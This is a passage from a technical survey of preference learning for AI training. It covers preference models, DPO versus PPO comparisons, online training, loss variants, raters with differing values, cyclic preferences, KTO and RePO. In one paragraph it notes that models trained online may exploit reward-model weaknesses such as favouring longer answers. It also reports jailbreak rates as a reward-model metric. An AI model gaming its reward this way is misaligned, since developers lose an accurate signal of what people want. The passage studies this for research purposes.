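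People could also label the same pairs under both the partial-return rule and the regret rule. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that partial-return labels show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while regret labels show whether the ticket was worth buying. A program would learn more from both kinds of labels than from either alone, provided it was also given the rule that produced each label.

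### Long recordings and moments that stand out

Three moves on a grid leave little room for memory or attention to affect a judgment. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, worked with recordings of 100 steps, about three seconds of video, and questioned two other assumptions of the partial-return model. One is that the reward for a step depends only on what happens at that step, and the other is that every step counts equally. Their score for a segment is

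$$f(\sigma) = \sum_t w_t(\sigma)\; \hat r(s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_t, a_t)$$

The reward r̂ at step t can depend on everything up to that point, and the weight w_t can depend on the whole segment, including later steps. If the reward ignores the past and all the weights are equal, the model becomes the partial-return model. A transformer learns both the reward and the weights from the labels. In one maze task, the learned weights rose sharply when a four-legged robot turned towards its goal or flipped over.

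The labellers were the researchers themselves, who supplied between 100 and 1,000 preferences per task. For comparison, Kim and colleagues had a scripted teacher label the same pairs by adding up each task's built-in reward without error. They then trained policies with one offline reinforcement learning algorithm and scored them by the built-in reward. These are averages over four datasets for each kind of task:

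| Task | Labels | Partial return | Reward with memory, equal weights | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Human | 20 | 24 | 49 |
| Maze | Scripted | 26 | 39 | 50 |
| Walking and hopping | Human | 62 | 71 | 84 |
| Walking and hopping | Scripted | 80 | 86 | 80 |
| Robot arm | Human | 73 | 69 | 75 |
| Robot arm | Scripted | 77 | 73 | 78 |

In the mazes, the new method beats partial return by 29 points with human labels and by 24 points with scripted labels, even though the scripted teacher judges by partial return. Most of the lead therefore can't come from a better account of human judgment. Kim and colleagues think that access to the past lets the network produce a reward that is easier to learn from, which benefits the algorithm.

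On the walking and hopping tasks, the lead is 21 points with human labels and almost zero with scripted ones, which looks more like evidence for the preference model. But a single hopping dataset accounts for 86% of the 21-point lead, and the partial-return learner's scores on it varied widely between runs. The comparison also changes the network along with the formula, and the middle column doesn't separate their effects because it uses an LSTM, an older kind of network, as well as equal weights.

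Kim and colleagues measured how often human labels differed from scripted ones and described the disagreement as quite high in all tasks. They warn that tests with scripted teachers can be misleading. In one example, the scripted teacher picks a robot that is nearer the goal but lying on its back, while the human picks the one still on its feet.

In this disagreement, the human labellers and the script were judging by different rewards. The written instructions told the labellers to mark down a robot that had fallen, even if it was closer to the goal, but the built-in reward ignored the fall. The disagreement therefore does not show that people combine rewards in an unusual way. This mismatch would remain under any preference model, and it makes the built-in reward a doubtful measure of what the labellers wanted. As a further check, Kim and colleagues compared the trained robots' behaviour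 without knowing which method had produced it, and preferred the robots trained with their own method.

A clearer case for memory is a hopping robot that learned from 300 human labels to do two backflips in one jump. The robot's current position doesn't show how many flips it has already done, so a reward based only on the current step can't reflect that number. The robot trained with such a reward failed to learn the trick.

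### What a taught reward leaves out

When experimenters teach people a price list, they know the true reward, but they also fix some of what a developer would need to find out. The delivery prices add up step by step because the designers made them that way. An experiment that uses them can test whether people judge by the sum or by the quality of the decisions, but not whether people's own wishes take the form of a sum. Wanting a double backflip is a simple example of a wish that does not take this form, at least if the reward depends only on the current position.

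All subjects also learned the same prices, so Knox and colleagues could pool the answers of 50 people as if they came from one. Annotators who bring their own preferences may want different things, and a program that fits one reward to all of them will treat part of that difference as noise. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their work does not consider how to handle people with different preferences.

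The size of the map matters especially for the regret model, because a subject who can see all 100 squares has a fair chance of noticing that a van is going the wrong way. It is not known whether people would still judge by regret in a task they could not see all at once, and the tired subjects in the spaceship game are a reason to doubt it.

These experiments also cannot show whether the preference model or the algorithm matters more. Knox and colleagues and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used almost exact planning with about six reward weights, and the seven people in Ghosal and colleagues' study gave labels to a program with exact inference. Weaknesses in the algorithm therefore had little chance to affect the results of these studies. Kim and colleagues used a realistic algorithm but did not vary it. A direct comparison would have to give the same human labels to several algorithms under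 each preference model. The delivery labels are public, but a competent algorithm would have little left to improve on that map.

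## Language models: changing the algorithm

The algorithm can fail much more easily with language models than in the delivery task, because the policy has billions of parameters and nobody can compute the best policy exactly. Researchers comparing algorithms usually keep the Bradley–Terry model and try to use the same starting model and data.

### PPO and DPO on the same data

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) made the best-known comparison in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They started with TÜLU 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters (13B), after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers. They trained this model with DPO and PPO separately on the same five preference datasets. Scores are averages over 11 benchmarks in six areas, and the model scored 56.8 before preference training.

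| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange (votes on a website) | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 (human) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF (human) | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar (synthetic) | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback (synthetic) | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO did better on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average, and the difference is statistically significant. Changing the dataset moved the score by 6.3 points under either algorithm.

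The average difference is small, but it combines larger gains and losses that partly cancel out. PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO in coding and 2.5 lower in truthfulness. It also scored 2.3 higher in safety, but that gain comes entirely from the Chatbot Arena dataset, in which volunteers compare chatbots. Averaged over the other four datasets, PPO was slightly less safe than DPO.

Ivison and colleagues also trained with DPO on 14 datasets, and the averages ran from 51.5 to 61.0. Without two sets of Chatbot Arena comparisons, the range narrows to 56.2 to 61.0. Training on the 2024 Chatbot Arena set lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1, apparently because the volunteers tended to prefer more toxic answers. More data did not reliably help, since 9,270 examples from one dataset did about as well as 158,530 from another. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), which also keeps DPO fixed,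 reports that a smaller, curated mixture beat larger single datasets.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* ranks preference data as most important, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts used during PPO training. The evidence for putting data first is good, but the algorithm and the reward model are almost tied. Replacing the 13B reward model with a 70B one added 0.6 points to PPO's average, about as much as switching from DPO to PPO. This gain is surprisingly small, given that the larger reward model was much better at picking the best of 16 responses. Most of its benefit after PPO training was in school mathematics, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%. Adding prompts about mathematics and code did not raise the overall average.

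This ranking leaves out the preference model because DPO and all the reward models used the Bradley–Terry loss. However, changing how responses were judged raised the average score as much as replacing DPO with PPO. UltraFeedback rates each response overall and on separate aspects. With the same prompts and responses, labels based on the overall rating led to an average of 60.3, and labels based on the mean of the aspect ratings led to 61.0. The different judging method changed the labels but not the preference model used to learn from them.

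### Settings that decide whether PPO works

Implementations of the same algorithm, such as PPO, can differ greatly in quality. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) started with a basic version of PPO and added three changes in turn. The first was advantage normalisation, which rescales the advantages to keep their size steady during training. The second was larger batches, which average each update over more responses. The third lets the reference policy slowly follow the current one, so that the KL penalty does not tie the model too closely to its starting point.

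| | Dialogue (reward score) | Introductory programming problems solved | Competition problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% |
| With advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% |
| With larger batches as well | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% |
| With a moving reference policy as well | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% |

The programming columns show how many problems the model solved within five attempts. Basic PPO made the model much worse at programming, so a researcher who tested only that version would have rejected the algorithm. The three changes together more than doubled the share of introductory problems the model solved. The reward for programming came from test cases, so these results involve no assumption about people.

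On dialogue, which used human comparisons, the same changes added only 0.012. DPO scored 0.611 on this scale, well below even basic PPO.

### Fresh responses from the current policy

One possible reason for PPO's lead is that it keeps generating new responses during training. DPO can use new responses too, so researchers can test the effect of this difference separately.

Xu and colleagues compared DPO and PPO on a safety task. After ordinary DPO, only 55% of the model's responses were safe, compared with 99.5% after PPO, partly because the preference dataset did not resemble the model's own responses. Fine-tuning the model on safe responses from that dataset before applying DPO raised the figure to 72%. They then had the fine-tuned model write new responses, labelled these with a reward model, and ran DPO on the resulting pairs. After two rounds of this, 99.7% of the responses were safe,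 about the same as with PPO, but they were still clearly less helpful than PPO's.

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests this more directly. They trained an 8B Llama model on users' requests to a chatbot and varied how often they copied the latest weights to the model that generates the training responses. They used two algorithms, DPO and GRPO. GRPO is a relative of PPO that samples several responses to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. The table gives scores on two tests of instruction following, averaged across two judges, both versions of GPT-4.

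| Training | Generator updated | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24.3 | 29.9 |
| DPO | Never | 45.8 | 38.8 |
| DPO | Every 10 steps | 70.5 | 52.1 |
| DPO | Every 5 steps | 69.7 | 54.2 |
| DPO | Every step | 71.6 | 56.6 |
| GRPO | Every step | 65.1 | 56.7 |

Updating the generator every ten steps added 25 points on one test and 13 on the other. Updating it at every step added little more. With fresh responses, DPO beat GRPO by 6.5 points on AlpacaEval and tied with it on Arena-Hard. On mathematics problems with checkable answers, online DPO and GRPO were within a point of each other, and both beat offline DPO by at least two points on every test.

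The offline runs also used the model's own responses, scored by the same reward model, but those responses were out of date because the model had generated them before training. The reward model did not change, so fresh responses added no new human judgments. They only supplied the existing reward model's scores for the kind of response the policy had begun to write. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) similarly explains that updates on the current policy's outputs expose ranking errors that are less visible in fixed comparisons.

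Some of the improvement may come from exploiting the reward model, which tends to score longer answers higher. Responses grew longer during the online runs. Lanchantin and colleagues accounted for length when they chose which version of each model to keep, and the AlpacaEval score also corrects for it, but the models may still have exploited other weaknesses in the reward model.

### Many algorithms with similar tuning

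If fresh responses gave PPO much of its lead, that lead should shrink or disappear when DPO gets them too. Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, provide a large test of this, because their version of DPO collects new preferences during training. They did more than 3,500 training runs with a 2B Gemma model. The number of algorithms is seventeen in the abstract, sixteen in the introduction and eighteen in the results table. Each algorithm had the same computing budget and a search over three values for each of three settings.

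A larger model judged whether the trained model's response was better than that of the SFT model it started from. These are the win rates for some of the algorithms:

| Algorithm | Summaries of Reddit posts | Helpful and harmless dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| DPO (online) | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| DQN | 35% | 42% |

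Online DPO beat PPO by about ten points on both tasks, the reverse of the 2024 results. Fresh data may not fully explain DPO's advantage, because the hyperparameter search for PPO covered the learning rate, KL penalty and sampling temperature, but not batch size, which had made a large difference in Xu and colleagues' experiments. For most algorithms, the best learning rate was the lowest one tested, so a lower one might have worked better.

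The gap between the best and worst algorithms is 40 points on summaries and 27 on dialogue. But the worst is DQN, an older method that learns the value of each action, and few developers would choose it for a language model. The ranking of the top algorithms is uncertain. With 200 prompts per comparison, a win rate near 70% has a standard error of about three points, and Spangher and colleagues put the judge's accuracy at only 70%. If the judge's mistakes were random, even a model that was better on every prompt would be expected to win just 70% of the time.

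IPO's results also don't fit the abstract's description of it as one of the consistently top-performing algorithms. It tied for second place on summaries but barely beat the SFT model on dialogue. Under the rule in the first section, IPO differs from DPO in its preference model, so not all of this spread is due to the algorithm.

GRPO's lead over PPO on these tasks doesn't hold in general. In *AgentArk* (2026), which trains models to reason, both algorithms used the same fixed reward model, and their accuracies differed by at most 0.7 points in eight tests.

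### New versions of the DPO loss

Researchers have proposed dozens of replacements for the DPO loss, usually reporting that the new one works better. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, implemented many of them in one program and carried out about 240 training runs on Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5B to 7B parameters. The main test was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The preference pairs came from the models' own attempts at such problems, not from human judgments. The study is therefore a fair test of optimisation on that task, but it can't show which loss best captures what people want.

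In the largest part of the study, Li trained a 1.5B model with DPO and 19 alternatives, using five random seeds for each. After a correction for the number of comparisons, none was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. SimPO drops the reference policy and divides the log-probability of each response by its length.

Li puts the effect of the loss function at about 1 point, compared with about 50 for model size, 10 for the general type of training and 9 for online data. The study's results don't support a figure that low. DPO averaged 49.8%, and the alternatives ranged from 11.5 points below it to 4.1 above. Only three of the 19 alternatives were within 1 point of DPO, and the median absolute difference was 2.4 points.

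Chance explains some of these differences, but probably not all. If all the losses were equally good, variation between seeds would give their averages a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. The actual figure is 2.4, even without SimPO and the next-worst variant. Five seeds are also too few to detect a useful improvement after such a strict correction. ORPO, which adds ordinary imitation of the chosen response to the preference loss, beat DPO by 4.1 points and still did not pass the test. So nobody has shown that these alternatives are better than DPO here, but that doesn't mean they make no difference.

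Li discovered that a bug had kept the training data in the same order for every seed, and repeated the main runs at 1.5B after fixing it. But in the study of DPO variants, 12 of the 20 losses reportedly reached identical final values on all five seeds. This is hard to reconcile with the varying accuracies in the table and makes any estimate of chance variation less reliable.

SimPO's poor result may partly reflect its settings. Li used β = 0.1 and a target margin of 0.5. Because SimPO averages log-probabilities over tokens, a pair meets that target only when the chosen response's tokens are typically about 150 times as probable as the rejected response's (e⁵ ≈ 148). The loss therefore keeps widening the gap long after a DPO loss would have had little effect. Li did not tune each variant separately, reasoning that practitioners seldom do.

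At 7B the order reversed, and SimPO came first with 85.8%, ahead of DPO with 83.9%. This ranking depends on the matching rule. Strict matching counts an answer only if it has the expected format, while flexible matching also accepts correct numbers elsewhere.

| 7B model trained with | Strict matching | Flexible matching |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 85.8% | 81.0% |
| DPO | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 81.4% | 83.1% |
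| KTO | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| SFT | 76.4% | 80.3% |

With flexible matching, DPO leads and SimPO is fourth of five. SimPO's rise at 7B therefore largely reflects the format of its answers. Format also distorts the comparison of model sizes. The untrained 3B model scored 10.7% with strict matching and 62.9% with flexible matching.

Other experiments support the main finding that a new loss rarely beats DPO. Lanchantin and colleagues tried adding a term that raises the probability of the chosen response, pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one, and combining the DPO and GRPO losses. None of these changes made a substantial difference on mathematics.

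Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, offer a check with less artificial data (this is Sharon Li, not the author of the Qwen study). They trained an 8B Llama model with eight losses on each of four preference datasets, some labelled by people and some by language models. They also kept DPO fixed and tried 13 ways of cleaning the data, which remove doubtful pairs or reverse their labels. A separate reward model scored the results. The table compares the gaps between the best and worst scores, counting uncleaned data as one of the options in the last column:

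| Dataset | Gap between losses | Gap between cleaning methods |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 1.76 | 3.32 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 2.75 | 5.30 |
| HelpSteer2 | 1.11 | 1.63 |

Cleaning produced the wider gap on three of the four datasets, partly because some cleaning methods made results much worse. A developer who already uses DPO will care more about the possible improvement than about this gap. DPO was the best of the eight losses on every dataset except HelpSteer2, where the best alternative scored 0.41 higher. Removing the pairs on which most of six public reward models disagreed with the label improved DPO on all four datasets, by 0.14 to 2.16. The size of that improvement is uncertain because the test used another reward model, and filtering data with reward models may well raise scores on such a test.

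Both lists of losses include IPO and KTO, which also change the preference model, so these tables don't isolate the effect of the algorithm.

### Where online training loses its lead

Li's figure of 9 points for online training comes from comparing two methods at one model size. SGRPO, a form of GRPO, scored 58.0% on GSM8K at 1.5B, 8.9 points above DPO. At 0.5B it scored slightly below DPO and took about 46 times as long to train. On MATH, a set of harder problems, the two 1.5B models scored 26.6% and 26.5%.

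Other online methods did much worse than SGRPO. GSPO, which computes its loss over whole responses instead of single tokens, reached 39.6% at 1.5B parameters after one pass through the data. CISPO, another variant, broke down and scored 5.2%. So the form of the loss can matter a lot in online training, even if most changes to DPO's loss make little difference.

Li also found that the algorithms differed by less than half a point on general reasoning tests. However, the untrained model scored within 0.3 points of every trained model. Training on school mathematics barely changed these scores, so the tests could not have revealed a difference between algorithms.

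With human preferences, fresh responses can even come with a worse result on the task the model was trained for. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained 8B Llama models on people's comparisons of Reddit summaries, and then tested them on both Reddit posts and news articles. The figures show how often a language-model judge preferred the model's summary to the human-written reference:

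| Training | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 59.6% | 36.1% |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% |
| SFT, then PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% |

On Reddit posts, offline DPO beat GRPO by 27 points and PPO by 46. On news articles, all three were within two points of each other. Karouzos and colleagues argue that DPO keeps reinforcing whatever distinguishes the chosen summaries in its fixed dataset, which helps only on similar text. But on Reddit posts, PPO scored below the SFT model it had started from, which they attribute partly to its known instability. PPO's small drop from Reddit posts to news articles is therefore not clear evidence that it generalises better.

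These results do not contradict those of Lanchantin and colleagues, who used a strong, ready-made reward model and always drew their DPO pairs from the model being trained. Karouzos and colleagues first had to fit a reward model to the Reddit comparisons, and the quality of its scores limits how well online training can work.

On the news articles, changing the data again had a larger effect than changing the algorithm. Karouzos and colleagues had a larger model write news summaries and labelled each one as better than the original reference. DPO, GRPO, KTO and ORPO all scored between 78% and 83% on news when trained on these pairs. SFT on the larger model's summaries alone scored 83%, so the improvement came mostly from copying a stronger model. Copying also made the summaries monotonous, with about a tenth of them following the same template. DPO did unexpectedly badly on a safety task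 with the other base model, OLMo. After SFT on the larger model's responses, 96% of OLMo's answers to a new type of harmful request were safe. Adding DPO on the same data reduced this to 63%, while KTO and ORPO kept it above 95%.

For a developer who trains offline with DPO, generating responses from the current policy is the algorithmic change most likely to bring a large improvement, provided that a good reward model is available to score them. Batch size and other reinforcement learning settings can matter as much, while new versions of the DPO loss seldom help and sometimes make results worse. Generating new responses also makes the policy depend more on the reward model, because the reward model labels every new batch. If it is based on a wrong assumption about how people choose, online training will apply the error to responses that no annotator saw.

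## Language models: changing the preference model

Some researchers who replace the Bradley–Terry model still assume that every response has a single true score, and change only the formula that links scores to choices. Others change their assumptions about the people who supply the labels, for instance by assuming that raters want different things, or that they judge a response by what it could have been. New formulas have so far made little difference to the models trained with them. New assumptions about people can change which response counts as best, but in most of the experiments where researchers attribute a gain to these assumptions, the training objective also changed.

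### Classifying winners and losers

In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) ask whether a reward model has to predict choice probabilities. Best-of-n sampling needs only the order of the responses, and any increasing transformation of the true reward preserves that order. They show that a model that predicts the labels accurately enough will mostly order responses correctly, if annotators make fewer mistakes when the difference in true reward between two responses is larger.

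Their alternative is to ignore the pairing and train an ordinary classifier to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. The classifier's log-odds that a response was chosen then serve as its reward. Suppose annotators choose A over B 98 times in 100. The Bradley–Terry model gives a reward gap of 3.9. The classifier gives A a score of 3.9 and B a score of −3.9, a gap of 7.8. By the rule from the first section, this changes the preference model, although the order of the responses stays the same. The wider gap doesn't matter for picking the best of several responses, but a policy trained with a KL penalty would behave as if the penalty had been halved.

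Sun and colleagues compared classifiers with the Bradley–Terry model in more than 12,000 runs, using responses from six language models to prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. Existing reward models simulated the annotators and mislabelled between 5% and 38% of the pairs. The learned reward models were small and used a fixed numerical summary of each response as input. They were tested on picking the best of 500 responses. The classifiers generally did better, and their performance fell less as the labels got noisier, but the Bradley–Terry model did better when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong. Sun and colleagues show these differences in charts, without exact figures.

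In every run, the simulated annotators chose by the Bradley–Terry formula, so no other preference model could describe them better. The classifiers' lead must therefore come from how well each method learns from limited, noisy data, which is a property of the algorithm.

Changing which responses are paired also helped. Annotators normally compare two responses to one prompt, but Sun and colleagues also paired responses to different prompts, which tend to differ more in quality and so are easier to judge. In one example they calculate, doubling the spread of the rewards raises the share of correct labels from 67.5% to 77.8%. Pairing across prompts helped most when the two responses to a prompt were of similar quality. However, although a reward model can score responses to unrelated prompts, such as a recipe and a piece of tax advice, people may find comparing them meaningless.

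### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

Developers can also ask people to rate each response separately. A regression reward model then learns to predict the rating by minimising the squared error, and needs no formula for how people choose between responses. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compared this approach with Bradley–Terry on the same prompts and responses. Annotators rated two responses on a five-point scale, then said which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. The team trained a 70B Llama model on each kind of label and tested it on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of responses in which the better one is known.

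They tried three losses on the comparisons. Here Δ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, and m is the strength of the preference, from 1 to 3:

$$\text{plain: } -\log\sigma(\Delta) \qquad \text{margin: } -\log\sigma(\Delta - m) \qquad \text{weighted: } -m\,\log\sigma(\Delta)$$

If 98 labels in 100 favour A and all have strength 3, the plain and weighted losses both infer a gap of 3.9, while the margin loss infers 6.9. The margin therefore changes the preference model, whereas the weights only change how much each pair counts. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench:

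| Reward model | Trained from scratch | Started from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0% | – |
| Bradley–Terry, plain | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Bradley–Terry, margin | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Bradley–Terry, weighted | 92.7% | 93.7% |

When trained from scratch, the regression model beat the best Bradley–Terry model by 0.3 points. That difference is too small to separate them, because an accuracy near 93% has a standard error of about half a point with this many test pairs. The best and worst models differ by 1.5 points, and the gap between the plain and weighted Bradley–Terry losses accounts for 1.2 of them. Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice between ratings and comparisons matters little as long as training uses all the information in the labels, including the strength of each preference.

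Cleaning the data mattered about as much as the choice of formula. The score of the best model in the table fell from 93.7% to 92.7% when the team kept the pairs on which annotators disagreed widely. It fell to 92.3% when they also used every annotation instead of the three most similar ones.

Training on ratings first and comparisons second worked better than training on either alone, seemingly because the comparisons contain information that the ratings lack. In 45.5% of pairs where annotators gave both responses the same helpfulness rating, they still consistently preferred one. When the team replaced the real comparisons with ones computed from the ratings, the second stage of training brought no improvement (92.9%).

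### Raters who want different things

All the models so far give each response one score, regardless of who is judging. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study what happens when choices also depend on information the reward model never receives, such as who the rater is or which instructions they followed. They call this hidden context.

For example, suppose a chatbot can answer a medical question in detail, answer it briefly, or refuse. 60% of raters value these responses at 10, 2 and 1 respectively, and the other 40% value them at 1, 3 and 2. Raters always choose the response they value more, and the developer collects unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over the three pairs of responses.

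| | Detailed | Brief | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to 60% of raters | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Value to 40% of raters | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Average value | 6.4 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Share of comparisons won | 60% | 70% | 20% |
| Fitted Bradley–Terry score | 1.24 | 1.55 | 0 |

The Bradley–Terry model ranks the brief answer first, even though the detailed answer has the highest average value and a majority prefers it to each of the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the fitted model always ranks responses by the share of comparisons they win, a voting rule called the Borda count. The brief answer wins 70% of its comparisons because everyone prefers it to a refusal. Without the refusals in the data, the detailed answer would lead by 0.41.

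Sun and colleagues' classifier has the same problem. Its score is the log-odds of winning against a random opponent, so with unlimited data it also ranks responses by Borda count. Switching from one formula to the other would not change the chatbot's top-ranked answer.

Borda counts also give raters a reason to lie. If the majority in the example claimed to prefer the refusal to the brief answer, the brief answer would win only 40% of its comparisons, and the detailed answer would come first.

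No other way of processing the same comparisons can always recover the average value. If the majority valued the detailed answer at 2.1 instead of 10, they would make the same choices, but its average value would drop to 1.66 and the brief answer would be best. Ratings could be used to distinguish the two cases, since Siththaranjan and colleagues show that least-squares regression converges to the average. They add that the average may not be desirable, because people with extreme preferences have a lot of influence on it. Different people would also have to mean the same thing by their ratings.

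Even when raters disagree, under mild conditions the Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by their average value if raters' deviations from the average follow the same distribution for every response. Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley–Terry formula from an assumption of this kind, that each rater adds a random personal bias to each response's score. The assumption fails when a response divides people, as the detailed answer does.

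Siththaranjan and colleagues' own method fits a distribution of values to each response instead of a single score. In one version, response a has a mean μ_a and a standard deviation s_a, and the probability that people choose a over b is

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second version learns probabilities for a list of possible values. They tested both on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which some raters chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The reward model does not receive the instruction, so the instruction is hidden context. The jailbreak rate below is the share of prompts designed to trick a chatbot for which the reward model scores a harmful response above a safe one.

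| Reward model | Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Bradley–Terry | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Bradley–Terry | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| List of values | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| List of values, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

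On its own, the new preference model slightly raised the jailbreak rate. The rate fell only when the researchers also switched to a cautious objective, which scores each response by the bottom 1% of its score distribution and so penalises responses that some raters would strongly dislike. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the preference model, although the cautious objective depends on that model to predict a distribution instead of a single score. The experiment also tested only the reward models and didn't train a chatbot on them.

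The fitted distributions can also reveal context that nobody recorded. In the version with means and spreads, the responses explained 89% of the variation in value for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% when the researchers mixed the two sets of labels.

### Preferences that run in circles

People's choices form a cycle if they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce this. Raheja and Pochhi explain that cycles can arise when different attributes decide different comparisons. Pooling the choices of several raters can also create a cycle, even if each rater is consistent. If three equal groups rank the responses ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one.

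A general preference model avoids the problem by taking both responses as input and predicting the choice directly. Without scores, however, there is no reward to maximise. Munos and colleagues' Nash learning instead treats training as a game between two policies. As Raheja and Pochhi define it, the goal is a policy π\* that wins at least half of its comparisons against every other policy π:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*,\; y' \sim \pi}\big[P(y \succ y')\big] \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}$$

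Suppose people prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 60% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same score, so it rates a policy that always answers A as highly as any other, even though C beats that policy 60% of the time. Nash learning would use each response a third of the time, and no other policy could beat that mixture more than half the time. Ignoring this cycle therefore lowers the win rate by at most 10 percentage points, though ignoring a stronger cycle could lower it more.

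Nash learning can also change the result when there are no cycles. In the medical example, it would choose the detailed answer, which beats both alternatives 60 to 40. But it can't account for how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot whose mostly wealthy users would rather not read about Pell Grants, US aid for low-income students. The information matters a great deal to a minority, but a policy that aims to win comparisons would leave it out.

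How much these methods can gain depends on how common cycles are, which is hard to establish. Raheja and Pochhi state that human preferences contain cycles, but don't say how often they occur. Many datasets can't be used to measure the rate, because a cycle needs three responses to one prompt and datasets such as HelpSteer2-Preference have only two. Even with three responses, one label per pair would be misleading, because random choices between equally good responses would form a cycle a quarter of the time. A reliable estimate would need repeated labels on the same three pairs, preferably from the same people.

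Wang and colleagues' experiments suggest that dropping scores lowers accuracy. They trained a version of their reward model that takes both responses together and outputs which is better. It reached 90.0% on RewardBench, compared with 91.5% for the plain Bradley–Terry model. Each test item is a single pair, so the ability to represent cycles could not have helped. Part of the gap may be due to the first model generating its answer as text while the Bradley–Terry model computes a score.

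Comparing Nash learning with DPO or PPO would not isolate the effect of the preference model, because Nash learning drops the scores but also replaces the reward with a win rate and needs an algorithm that can solve a game. IPO also optimises a win rate, but against a fixed opponent.

### Gains, losses and a reference point

KTO, or Kahneman–Tversky optimization, borrows from prospect theory the idea that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. It needs only a label of "good" or "bad" for each response, so developers can use it without comparisons. With h(x, y) as in DPO, it maximises

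$$\lambda_w\,\sigma\big(h(x, y_{\text{good}}) - z\big) + \lambda_l\,\sigma\big(z - h(x, y_{\text{bad}})\big)$$

The reference point z estimates how far the policy has moved from the starting model. The weights λ_w and λ_l can make losses count more than gains. The logistic function σ flattens out on both sides, so differences far from the reference point matter little.

This flattening changes how training responds to disagreement. Suppose raters call a response good 98 times in 100 and the two weights are equal. With z held fixed, the objective for this response is 0.02 + 0.96σ(h − z), which keeps rising as h rises, so the best score is infinite. The result would be the same with 51 favourable labels in 100. KTO therefore follows the majority on each response, while Bradley–Terry estimates the size of a gap from how often people disagree. KTO also gives little weight to labels that strongly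 contradict the current score. If a label conflicts with that score by 5, its pull on the score is about 0.007 in KTO and 0.993 in DPO. As with RIME's filter, this helps only if the label is a mistake.

When KTO and DPO perform differently, the cause can be KTO's assumptions about psychology, its use of single responses instead of pairs, or this resistance to unusual labels. KTO did worse than DPO on Li's 7B model, but much better in the experiments from the paper that introduced a regret-based method for language models.

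### Regret as a training objective

Kim and colleagues (2026) introduced regret-based preference optimization (RePO) for language models. They argue that people judge a piece of reasoning by where it is likely to lead and by what the writer could have done instead. Their version of regret assumes that after each step the writer continues as they usually would, rather than in the best possible way as in the first section's definition, so it depends on who wrote the response.

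In practice, RePO adds a term to DPO's score. For each step, this term is the average log-probability that the new policy assigns to the later steps, relative to the model that generated them. When these terms are summed over a response, the last steps get the most weight. In a 100-token response where each step is one token, the last token gets an extra weight of about 5.2 and the second token about 0.01.

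Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7B and 4B parameters on two sets of preferences, one for instruction following and one for mathematics:

| | AlpacaEval, 1.7B | Arena-Hard, 1.7B | Arena-Hard, 4B | MATH, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 23.9 | 23.4 | 44.5 | 56.7 |
| KTO | 34.7 | 30.4 | 63.9 | 67.4 |
| RePO | 36.6 | 27.1 | 60.1 | 65.5 |

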